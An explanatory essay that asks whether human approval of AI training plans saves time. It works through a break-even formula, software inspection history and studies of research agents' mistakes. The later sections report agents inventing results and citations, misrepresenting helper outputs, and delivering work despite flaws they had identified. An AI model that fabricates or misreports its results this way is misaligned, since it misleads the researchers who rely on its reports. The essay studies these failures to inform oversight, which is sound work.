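# Can Human Review Speed Up Automated AI Research by Catching Errors?

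## Automated AI research and the human approval step

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. It ranges from a chatbot that drafts a few lines of code for a person to paste in to an AI research agent, which plans, codes, runs and reports experiments with little or no human help. Leading AI companies now rely on such agents daily, and some of the agents' work goes into a successor model, a more capable model developed partly or wholly by an existing one.

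Some scientists want a person involved in that process. Human sign-off is a rule that a named person must approve a plan before the work it describes may start. Its supporters want it mainly for safety, and its critics answer that waiting for a person slows the work. A less familiar argument for sign-off is that it could save time, because a person who reads the plan may catch a mistake that would otherwise waste weeks of computing. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of how companies build a model.

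### From idea to finished model

Outsiders know only roughly how AI research is done. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found little research on what the work consists of. The report divides the work roughly by job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide who gets how much compute (processing capacity, which companies measure in chip-hours or money). Research engineers write the code, monitor the experiments, fix bugs and assemble datasets.

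A new model starts with ideas for changes, such as a different mixture of training data or a new way of scoring the model's answers. A person or an AI agent writes the code for each change. Researchers then run a small-scale test, which takes little compute. They train two small models that differ only in the change, give both the same compute, and compare the results. They often repeat the test at several model sizes, because a gain that shrinks as the model grows is of little use.

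Then somebody must decide which of the surviving changes to combine. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains why this matters in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog. A change that makes training four times as efficient is a "compute multiplier" of 4. With it, the company can train the same model on 25 units of compute instead of 100, or use the 100 to train a model that would have needed 400. Gains from several changes can compound. As an invented example, suppose three changes have multipliers of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 in small-scale tests. If the effects simply multiply, the combined multiplier is 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.5 = 2.34. But if the 1.5 came from a bug in the test and the change actually makes training slightly less efficient, with a multiplier of 0.9, the combined multiplier is only 1.40. The team may not learn this until it has trained the big model.

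The team uses the chosen recipe in the large training run. A training run is any computation, lasting hours to months, that produces or improves a model, and the large one can occupy many thousands of chips at once. The team saves checkpoints along the way so that it can restart the run from one of them after a crash or a mistake. The large run is often several runs in a row, since companies usually train a model to predict text first and then train it further on tasks with rewards. The last step is evaluation, in which the team tests what the model can do and how it behaves. After that, the company may use the model internally and perhaps release it.

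A company could require human approval at any of these stages. Before the code is written, there is little to review and little at stake. Approving every small-scale test would mean reviewing a great many experiments, most of which use too little compute to justify an afternoon of someone's time. The obvious place for approval is between choosing the changes and starting the large run, when the plan is concrete and most of the compute has not yet been used. A person could also decide whether to continue the run at a checkpoint, after it has used part of the compute, or whether to approve the finished model for use.

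### How much of the work AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from near zero in February 2026 to roughly $600 by late August, according to a company chart that Willison describes.

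Agents have also done research beyond writing code. Anthropic reports an experiment in which Claude-powered agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured progress from how well the weak supervisor does alone to how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and problems like this make it risky to move from small tests to a large run.

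People at Anthropic still choose the problems and decide which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. The company tried to measure how long that might last. It took 129 moments from real research sessions where the researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the human's or the model's step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the human's move had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. So Claude is fairly good at spotting a better path when a person has taken a poor one. Human approval depends on whether people can spot the problem when Claude has taken a poor path, which Anthropic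 did not test.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November 2026. Its staff spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times that rate would not surprise them.

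That estimate rests partly on an index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other choices of analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. It also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although researchers spoke of "signs of life".

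Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic was allowed to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the published version of a number can leave out a lot. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. "About twice" is a reasonable working figure for late 2026, but an uncertain one.

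In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed about four times the output they would have had without AI, which is much smaller than the eightfold rise in code. Anthropic suspects that even the fourfold figure is somewhat high. It attributes such gaps to the parts of a process that have not sped up and so limit the whole, including human code review.

### Who proposes approval, and of what

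In 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists made a prominent demand for human approval in a statement issued in Beijing through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Under its first red line, "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", which Toner and colleagues cite, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so it covers training successors. The statement does not specify who should approve, on what evidence or how early. Clymer, Duan, Cundy and colleagues discussed the red line in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) and noted that the criteria for meaningful human approval remained unclear.

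Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe shared the worry that automation leaves people with less understanding of the research and less control over it, and that faster progress leaves them less time to notice problems and react. They did not settle on strong policy recommendations, but they were most interested in transparency. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has a *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* that focuses on AI that develops its own successors. The institute wants to identify risk thresholds, work out monitoring and escalation pathways, and write guidance with developers. It reports broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like". Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first post in the initiative's series, discusses how to distinguish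 routine AI development from recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

Any sign-off rule needs an answer to Jackson's question, because someone has to know which runs the rule covers. A numerical threshold may not settle it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If a sign-off rule had taken effect at that threshold, the two organisations might well have disagreed about whether it applied.

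Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A pause stops all work until some condition is met, whereas sign-off delays one plan until a person has read it.

An article from The Conversation describes a requirement, for some months at least, that the most advanced models get authorisation before release. It also calls for a right to inspect AI companies, because a model that is quickly improving itself could be out of human control before the public ever sees it. Toner and colleagues report that companies often set new models to work on AI research before releasing them, so one internal model could help build the next, and so on, without a release rule ever applying. A release review can keep a bad model off the market, but it comes too late to save the computing used to train it. Only approval to train can make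 up for its delay by saving computing, as the speed argument requires.

### The objection and the reply

Approval takes time that rivals without the rule will not lose. If Anthropic moves at twice its earlier pace, a week's halt loses roughly what used to be two weeks of progress, or between 1.3 and 3 weeks on METR's range. This assumes that the whole company waits while one person reads, which isn't necessary. Anthropic argues that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe, and that a pause by one company alone would mostly change who is in front. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even where they dislike the effects.

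Defenders of sign-off can accept all of this and still dispute the overall conclusion. Neither Anthropic's essay nor the report by Toner and colleagues gives their full reply. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) comes close. It claims that people and AI doing research together would get further, faster and more safely than AI improving itself. But that is an argument for collaboration, which involves much more than approving a plan. The full reply, pieced together, is as follows.

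1. Some plans for large training runs still contain a serious fault after all other checks, including automated checks (tests, monitors and AI reviewers that examine work without a person). A serious fault is a mistake in code, data or design that would force a rerun or lead to a wrong conclusion. The share of plans that still contain one is the residual fault rate.
2. Carrying out a faulty plan costs much more time and compute than reading it.
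3. A human reviewer finds some of these faults before the run starts. The share of the faults present that a reviewer finds is the catch rate.
4. Without the reviewer, the team would notice most of these faults late, when going back to a checkpoint no longer recovers much of the loss.
5. Reviews take time, and so do false rejections, the sound plans that a reviewer stops or sends back. On average, both together cost less time than the faults that reviewers catch would have cost.
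6. So a company with sign-off reaches its successor model sooner, on average, than the same company would without it.

The first four premises could all be true and the conclusion still false if faults are rare or reviewers are slow. The conclusion therefore also depends on the comparison in premise 5, which requires numbers that a break-even formula can organise.

Premise 3 seems the most likely to fail as AI improves. Anthropic says people are still better than AI at judging which results to trust, a skill that reviewers of training plans need. But Toner and colleagues note that researchers already struggle to fully understand what today's systems produce. A reviewer who cannot understand a plan will approve or delay it more or less at random.

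If human review saves time, companies have good reason to do it without a rule, because a company that loses months to a bad run bears that loss itself. Some review already happens. An article in Stuff attributes the slowness of today's improvement cycles partly to the human approval that each one requires in some form. A rule requiring review would therefore add only the reviews that companies had decided to skip, and these would save time only if companies in a race were skipping checks that would have made them faster.

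## When a review saves more time than it takes

The argument that sign-off saves time rests on premise 5, that the faults reviewers catch would have wasted more time than the reviews take. Whether that is true of a given kind of run depends on seven quantities.

- *p* is the residual fault rate among the plans that reach the reviewer.
- *c* is the reviewer's catch rate.
- *L* is the time the company loses if a serious fault gets into the run.
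- *F* is the time it takes to fix the same fault before the run starts.
- *D* is the delay, meaning the time by which the review postpones the start.
- *f* is the false rejection rate, counted as a share of the sound plans.
- *R* is the time that one false rejection costs.

### The break-even formula

Without a reviewer, the company loses L every time it runs a faulty plan, so it loses p·L per plan on average. With a reviewer, it loses D on every plan, faulty or not. If the plan is faulty and the reviewer finds the fault, the company also spends F on the fix but escapes L. If the reviewer misses the fault, the company loses L as before. If the plan is sound but the reviewer stops it anyway, the company loses R. Subtracting the average loss with a reviewer from the average loss without one gives the expected time saved by one review:

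S = p·c·(L − F) − D − (1 − p)·f·R

The first term, the only gain, is the chance that the reviewer catches a real fault multiplied by the time saved by catching it early. D has no probability in front of it because the company incurs it with every review. The last term is the average time lost to false rejections, which can only happen to sound plans, a share 1 − p of the total.

Suppose a review delays a large training run by 3 days (D), and the reviewer catches 40% of serious faults (c). A fault that gets into the run wastes 45 days (L), while fixing it beforehand takes 2 (F). If p is the chance that a plan has a serious fault and the reviewer never rejects a sound plan, the expected saving in days, S, is 0.4 × 43 × p − 3, or 17.2p − 3. Review therefore saves time only if p exceeds 3 ÷ 17.2, or about 17%. If the reviewer also rejects 5% of sound plans (f), and each of those rejections wastes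 5 days (R), the threshold rises to (D + f·R) ÷ (c·(L − F) + f·R), which is 3.25 ÷ 17.45, or about 19%.

If 20% of plans are faulty, just above that threshold, the four possible outcomes look like this:

| Outcome | How often | Days lost without review | Days lost with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty plan, reviewer finds the fault | 8% | 45 | 5 |
| Faulty plan, reviewer misses it | 12% | 45 | 48 |
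| Sound plan, reviewer approves | 76% | 0 | 3 |
| Sound plan, reviewer rejects | 4% | 0 | 8 |

Runs average 9 days without review and 8.76 days with it, so a review saves about six hours on average. But in 92 of 100 cases, the review only adds time. A company that judged the rule by its last ten runs could easily conclude that it was useless, or that it was indispensable if one review happened to catch an error.

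Manufacturers have long had a simpler version of this calculation. The statistician W. Edwards Deming argued in 1986 against inspecting samples of incoming parts. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) gives Deming's tipping point, the defect rate above which a factory should inspect every part, as the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. The formula above reduces to that ratio, D ÷ L, if the reviewer catches everything, never rejects a sound plan and needs no time for fixes. In the example, the ratio would be 3 ÷ 45, or about 7%, and the reviewer's 40% catch rate accounts for most of the rise from there to 17%.

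SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists the assumptions behind Deming's rule. One is that a defective part always makes the final product fail its test. That isn't safe to assume for a training plan, because a model can come out worse than it should have been and still look fine. Plans also vary far more than parts from one supplier do, so a company can review only the plans where p or L looks high, instead of all or none.

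The threshold also depends on how fast the rest of the work goes. If AI halves both L and F while the review still takes 3 days, the threshold rises from 17% to about 35%. The real increase would probably be smaller, because much of L is training time, which depends more on chips than on how quickly agents write code. Still, if the rest of the work speeds up and the reviewer doesn't, the reviewer needs to find more faults, or more serious ones, for the review to save time.

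### What a fault costs once it is in the run

L varies more than any of the other quantities. The length of the planned run gives only a rough upper limit, because L depends heavily on how soon somebody notices the error. BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, trained for three and a half months on 384 GPUs. During the run, copies of the model's weights on different GPUs drifted apart, while the loss (the measure of prediction error that engineers watch) looked normal. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team took 10 days to notice the fault and 4 more to diagnose and fix it.

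If those 14 days were the whole loss, and the other numbers were those of the invented example, review would pay only if more than 62% of plans were faulty. Had nobody noticed until the end, L would have been about 105 days and the threshold about 7%. (Whether a person reading the plan would have spotted this particular fault is doubtful, but that is a question about c.)

Silent faults are common enough to matter. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2026) checked five newly released models on three training frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. In one silent case, the software loaded gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with some of its weight matrices transposed, and training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. The loss then fell as it should and the run passed the checks for stable training, but anyone who knew to expect a starting loss of 1.48 could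 have stopped it within minutes.

Wen and colleagues also cite a study of 400 sampled program failures on a Microsoft platform. Only 24% of the failures happened during model evaluation, but they accounted for 81% of the GPU time used by the failed programs. Evaluation comes last, so the computing has already been done by the time these programs fail.

Loud faults, by contrast, can surface quickly. One eight-node run at Amazon ran out of memory in its first training step, and Wen and colleagues reproduced the error on a single node in about three minutes. Holding every run for three days to catch mistakes like that would be absurd. But diagnosis can take much longer. On another production platform they cite, engineers needed an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose an escalated training failure, and L should include that time too.

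L also depends on how much work the team can recover from a checkpoint. Large runs often stop for reasons no reviewer could prevent. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, treats interruptions and restarts as expected. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) puts the overhead of stopping, diagnosing and resuming at several hours to days. When a chip breaks on day 30, the team resumes from a checkpoint saved shortly before.

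A mistake in the plan is usually present from the first step, so every checkpoint contains it and restoring one recovers nothing. Checkpoints help when the mistake takes effect later. If the wrong data enters on day 30 and someone notices on day 45, restoring the checkpoint from day 30 limits the loss to 15 days plus the time for diagnosis. If diagnosis takes 2 days, L is 17 and the threshold in the example rises to 50%.

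Even a good checkpoint can fail to restore the run properly. In 5 of the 61 problems at Amazon, the resumed run differed from the one the team had saved, and none of the five raised an error. In one case the optimizer, which updates the weights, lost its step count. The resumed run's loss differed from an uninterrupted run's by up to 3.7%, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%. A team that relies on checkpoints to keep L small should test that runs restore correctly from them.

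Some mistakes only make a run slower. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that engineers training Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, gained 13.7% in speed by fixing a mismatch of number formats. Leaving the mismatch in place would add about 6 days to a run that should take 45. That is worth fixing, but it would not justify a review on its own. Even if every plan had the problem, a reviewer who caught it 40% of the time would save an average of less than 2.5 days per run, while the review would delay each run by 3 days.

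### Small experiments that steer large ones

For short experiments, waiting for a review can take longer than the review could save. Suppose an agent wants to run a 6-hour experiment and has to wait 12 hours for a person, perhaps because it is night. If the agent skipped the review and the experiment turned out to be worthless, rerunning it would take 6 hours. So even if every experiment has a fault, the reviewer finds every fault, and fixes take no time, each review still loses 6 hours.

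The exception is a wrong result that people go on to use. In the previous section's invented example, a bug in a small test made a slightly harmful change look like a gain. Let q be the chance that a faulty small experiment spoils a later large run, wasting 45 days (1,080 hours). L is then 6 + 1,080q hours.

At q = 2%, L is about 28 hours, and a reviewer who catches 40% of faults saves less time than a 12-hour wait takes, even if every experiment is faulty. At q = 20%, L is 222 hours, and if a fix takes an hour, the same review saves time once about 14% of experiments are faulty. Whether reviewing a small experiment saves time therefore depends mostly on how the result will be used.

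When an experiment starts, often nobody knows whether later work will rely on its result. A team might run a hundred small-scale tests and base its large run on five of them. A reviewer who holds up all hundred to check them will spend most of the time on results that nobody uses. It makes more sense to check those five when the plan for the large run comes up for approval, since that delays one start instead of a hundred. But the reviewer then sees only the experiments that seemed to work, and misses any good idea that the team dropped because of a bug.

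### Calendar time and compute

S measures calendar time. A company also cares about chip-hours, and a review can lose calendar time but still save chip-hours, because chips can do other work while a plan waits for approval.

In the example without false rejections, if 10% of plans are faulty, the review delays the successor model by 1.28 days on average. But if the chips do equally useful work during the wait, the whole 45-day loss is training time, and fixing a plan takes almost no compute, the review saves 10% × 40% × 45 = 1.8 days of the whole cluster's time, which the company can use for other work.

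A review can also save calendar time but lose cluster time. Suppose the company has reserved the cluster and has nothing else ready to run, so the chips sit idle during the 3-day review. Suppose too that only 20 of the 45 lost days are spent training, and that other teams use the chips for the other 25 while engineers look for the cause. If 25% of plans are faulty, the review saves 1.3 calendar days on average. But it saves an average of only 2 days of cluster time, and it leaves the cluster idle for 3.

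D is therefore how long the review delays the start of the run, not how long the reviewer spends reading. If an earlier run will occupy the chips for two more days, a three-day review postpones the start by one day, and the threshold in the example falls from 17% to about 6%. A company could make D very small by scheduling reviews while the chips are busy.

This point also counts against requiring sign-off before a run starts. The company could start the run at once while the reviewer reads the plan. If the reviewer finds a fault, the company stops the run and has wasted three days of computing. If not, it has lost nothing. Compared with making every run wait, this saves D·(1 − p·c) days on average, which is positive unless every plan is faulty and the reviewer catches every fault. With 20% of plans faulty and a catch rate of 40%, it saves an average of 2.76 days per run and wastes about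 a quarter of a day of cluster time.

So an argument from speed alone supports prompt review, but not a rule that the run must wait for it. Defenders of sign-off need another reason to make the run wait. The obvious one is safety, if the run could do harm before anyone had read the plan. Another is that people may find it harder to stop an expensive run than to refuse permission to start it, which would make c lower for a review after the run starts.

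### The older argument about software

Software engineers began much the same debate in the 1970s. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described a procedure used at IBM. A team of about four, typically a trained moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester, read the material separately and then met for no more than two hours at a time. One of them paraphrased the design or code aloud while the others looked for errors. They recorded the errors without trying to fix them in the meeting. Whoever had written the design or code fixed them afterwards, and the moderator checked the fixes.

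Fagan calculated the net effect in programmer-hours, much as the formula does in days. For each thousand lines of code, inspecting the finished design saved 94 hours, and inspecting the code after it first compiled saved 51. A third inspection, after the programmers had tested their own units, lost 20 hours. With the first two inspections, coding was 23% more productive than with none. In a separate trial at the insurer Aetna, a program took 46.5 programmer-days, including inspections, compared with the 62 predicted by an estimating tool. This comparison is weak because nobody wrote the same program without inspections.

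According to Fagan, the savings came from fixing errors early, because rework late in the process took 10 to 100 times as much programmer time. He did not count machine time. A quarter of a century later, in *A History of Software Inspections*, Fagan (2002) still maintained that inspections cut both delivery time and cost.

Barry Boehm, another software engineer, generalized the point about rework. According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013), his 1976 curve showed the relative cost of fixing a defect rising with each phase of development, and a later version added a flatter line for small projects. For large projects, the cost rises about a hundredfold before the software reaches the customer.

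The evidence for this effect was weaker than its fame suggests. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation back to Boehm's 1981 book or related works. The book drew on four sources, including Fagan's paper, so Fagan and Boehm are not independent evidence. Menzies and colleagues also examined a 2004 report on NASA projects that listed nine sources as studies of the effect. Of those nine, only Boehm's book was based on real project data, and four of the others were fictitious examples.

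They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged the minutes they took to find, fix and check each defect. Design mistakes took a median of 11 minutes to resolve in design review and 13 in system testing. Requirements mistakes took a median of 13 minutes in requirements review, 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing. Only mistakes from the planning phase showed a statistically distinguishable rise, from 8 minutes to 24. Even the slowest tenth of fixes showed nothing close to a hundredfold increase.

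A smaller dataset supports the same conclusion. Shape of Code's *increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021) plotted about 7,000 defects from one project and fitted a curve in which the time to fix a mistake grows with the square root of the number of phases between making it and finding it. On that curve, a mistake found after four times as many phases would take twice as long to fix.

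Menzies and colleagues don't claim that the effect never occurs. Their projects were mostly short, with a median team of six, and all of them used a method that requires a lot of effort in early review. The data doesn't cover defects found after delivery. The effect may still occur in very large systems, and better tools may have removed it elsewhere by making old code easy to change.

A separate criticism is that inspections cause delays. In *A Review of Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and Votta (1995) called it simplistic to justify inspections by the later costs they avoid, because this ignored the schedule. A release of AT&T's telephone-switching software could need about 1,500 inspections, and they estimated that these had lengthened one release from 60 weeks to 70.

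*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), a later study by the same team, covered 88 code inspections at Lucent. The median effort was 22 person-hours per thousand lines, or less than 7 person-hours for a typical unit of 300 lines. Yet the median inspection took 21 working days from the request to the last repair. Most of that time was spent waiting for a meeting or for the code's author to start the repairs. The developers had other work in the meantime, so the 21 days don't count as D, but they would if no other work could go ahead.

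The 1995 review also showed how easily an analyst can inflate the savings. A project at Hewlett-Packard reported that 90 hours of inspection had saved a net 618 hours. The inspections had found 12 critical defects and 78 less serious ones. The analysts counted each critical defect as saving 20 hours of later testing and each of the others as saving 6. But earlier tests on the same project were finding defects in about 6 hours each. If those tests would have found the critical defects too, the net saving falls to 450 hours. If only the critical defects are counted, at 6 hours each, the inspections took 18 hours more than they saved.

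### What carries over to training runs

Boehm's factor of 100 does not carry over to training runs. Neither does its refutation, because it concerns minutes of human effort. Correcting a wrong learning rate probably takes a few minutes whether someone finds it before the run or after. Most of the lost time is the machine time needed to repeat the training, which Fagan left out. Menzies and colleagues themselves say that calendar time and computing time would give a fuller picture.

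One of their explanations for the missing effect is that modern tools make old work easy to revise. That explanation is also much weaker for a trained model. A programmer can change a line written months ago and rebuild the program, but a team that fed the model the wrong data in the first week generally has to train it again from that point.

Fagan's method of accounting applies well here, and so does his example of an inspection that lost 20 hours. A check finds less when other good checks come before it, so p has to be the residual rate. For the same reason, the Hewlett-Packard figures suggest caution in estimating L. If an automated check would have stopped the run on its second day, the reviewer who found the fault first saved about two days, not 45.

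Fagan also thought that programmers learned from seeing their own errors within days of making them. An AI research agent may not learn this way, but a company can get a similar effect by turning each fault into a test. At Amazon, every diagnosis ends with the check that would take the least work to catch the same problem again. A company that did this with its reviewers' findings would benefit more from each one than the formula shows, because p would fall for later plans.

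## How often AI research agents make serious mistakes

In the invented example, review breaks even when about 17% of plans contain a serious fault that every other check has missed. No leading AI company appears to have published this percentage for its own training runs. The closest evidence is from studies where researchers gave AI agents a research problem and then examined the work. Agents working on their own made serious mistakes in most open-ended projects, but many of those mistakes would never reach a large training run.

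### Six days on an unpublished question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who had spent months on each question and written the original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

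One question was whether researchers can break a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from data tables and lose accuracy without warning when the incoming data changes. The agent had to design an alarm that used the model's inner workings to detect harmful changes. In both cases the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits, separate GPU credits, and access to the open web.

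The agents handled the engineering well. They read the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. The only technical obstacle they couldn't get past was a bug in OpenClaw, the software that ran them, and people had to patch it. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 (reject) and the TabPFN paper scored 1 out of 6 (strong reject). After reading the logs, Kirgis and colleagues attributed the poor quality of the research to five failings.

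The most worrying mistake for a training plan is misjudging how much evidence a question needs. The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly based on data it had altered artificially. It then concluded that the model's inner workings offered no advantage at all, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". The agent instead proposed a simpler alarm, which scored 0.76 on artificial changes but only 0.60 on real ones. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect alarm scores 1.

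The agents also responded uncreatively when a design was weak. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later, but the agents mostly answered by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when a better experiment would have helped more. They reran experiments and added checks, but neither agent changed its basic approach after about the first ten hours, although both could have started over by handing the question to a fresh copy that knew nothing of the failed attempts.

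The agents also managed time and money poorly. The personas agent set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after 5, and both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. The last failing was instruction drift, in which an agent acknowledges a rule early on and later ignores it. Both papers ran over the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Instruction drift could be expensive in a training plan. A company that tells its agents to repeat every small-scale test at three model sizes can't assume that they are still doing so on the fourth day.

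Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, Codex, but the result was little better. This agent did find a dataset with real changes in it, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, leaving little for testing its chosen method properly.

However, agents correct some of their errors before anyone else looks at the work. Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the finished papers. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught the problem each time. The personas agent overturned its own main claim by giving a rival method the same training budget.

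Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. A low score doesn't always mean a paper has a serious fault, since reviewers also reject papers that are sound but dull. The TabPFN paper did have a serious fault, because its main conclusion went far beyond what the experiments could support.

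### Eight hundred runs

In a much larger but less detailed study, also from August 2026, Fei, Liu and colleagues built 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields (*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*). The agents were told what the field believed and what remained unexplained, but not what the paper had found. Eight combinations of model and agent software attempted every task once, with four hours for each attempt. Another AI agent then reviewed the logs, code, data and final report of all 800 runs and matched the problems to 45 failure patterns that human experts had identified in runs from the same set.

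It recorded 12,712 failures, or about 16 per run. The table gives the share of runs with each of the main implementation, analysis and fabrication problems. It also shows Opus 4.8, which had the fewest failures overall, and Qwen3.7-Max, which had the most.

| Problem | All runs | Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code differs from the stated method | 72.1% | 63% | 87% |
| Circular validation, such as testing a model on data it generated | 69.0% | 65% | 69% |
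| Unhandled errors, numerical overflow or uncontrolled randomness | 25.8% | 8% | 44% |
| Conclusion does not follow from the results | 77.5% | 80% | 77% |
| Bug or noise reported as a discovery | 52.4% | 50% | 50% |
| Missing or misused statistics | 51.9% | 52% | 49% |
| Invented citations or experimental steps in the report | 39.0% | 14% | 44% |
| Invented results | 15.6% | 3% | 36% |

Opus 4.8 made far fewer execution errors than Qwen3.7-Max and invented results much less often, but it was just as likely to draw a conclusion that its results did not support. If future models improve in the same uneven way, the failures that are easiest to notice will disappear first, and agents will seem more reliable than they are.

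The most common pattern, found in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent identified a severe flaw in its own work and delivered the work anyway. One agent compared a simple model with a neural network for predicting the heating and cooling load of buildings, and the simple model won by 22.4%. But the neural network's predictions were hardly better than always guessing the average. The agent wrote in its review section that this made the result "uninterpretable", yet it still put the 22.4% in the opening summary instead of retraining the network, which would have been a small job.

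A broken baseline like this one could easily make a useless change to a training recipe look like a compute multiplier if the agent set up the company's current recipe badly before comparing the new one with it.

Some failures come from carelessness with numbers. An agent simulating zinc levels in cells cited a normal range of 10 to 100 picomolar, but its simulated healthy cell had 0.46 picomolar. It then reported that zinc in cancer cells was 640 to 1,300 times higher than in the healthy cell. With a baseline in the cited range, the increase would have been between 6 and 60 times.

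These percentages are probably too high as estimates of serious faults. The AI judge normally had to document at least 28 issues per run, and if it fell short, it had to try again and find at least five more than before. With that quota, it would report issues even in a sound run. The patterns also vary in importance. For example, a report that describes a slightly different procedure from the one in the code may still reach the right answer. Fei and colleagues call the frequencies indicative and note that the short time limit may have caused some of the failures.

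### Rediscovering published results

Both studies rely on a judge to decide whether the work was good. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead used questions with published answers. It gave agents the question, datasets and measure of success from each of 30 papers on how language models behave, but withheld the experimental design and findings. It then compared each agent's claims with the paper's. The score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of the agent's claims that match the paper with the share of the paper's claims that the agent found.

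The best system, Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7. Wang and colleagues ran most of the tests in August 2025, so the score itself is out of date. Their classification of errors has aged better. They traced each error to the stage of research where it began:

- In planning, an agent chose a method unlike the original one, for instance by leaving out a control, or set out to answer a different question.
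- In implementation, it wrote code that corrupted the results, for instance by failing to extract the models' answers and so scoring them all as wrong.
- In execution, it ran too few samples, got caught in a loop, or stopped after writing the script.
- In drawing conclusions, it ran the right experiment and misread the data.

Most errors began in planning or in drawing conclusions. One task was to test whether a model predicts higher medical costs for patients of some races. The original researchers removed every sign of race from the patients' notes, then added back a single race label and compared the predictions. The agents tended to add the label to notes that still contained other clues to race, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of race. No system averaged above 34.2 on this task, and two scored zero every time.

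Planning errors may matter less in experiments that need more computing. In a separate set of such tasks, about how neural networks learn, failures came mainly from implementation and execution rather than planning. Training runs are more like those tasks than like questions about racial bias, so a fault in a training plan may well be an ordinary bug.

An agent that disagrees with a paper may be right, so Wang and colleagues checked for this by sorting the agents' false claims. For the three stronger systems, about two thirds of these claims contradicted the published finding outright, and at most 11% were plausible alternatives. The check assumes the papers are correct, but they had passed peer review at leading conferences, and it seems unlikely that many were wrong about their central results.

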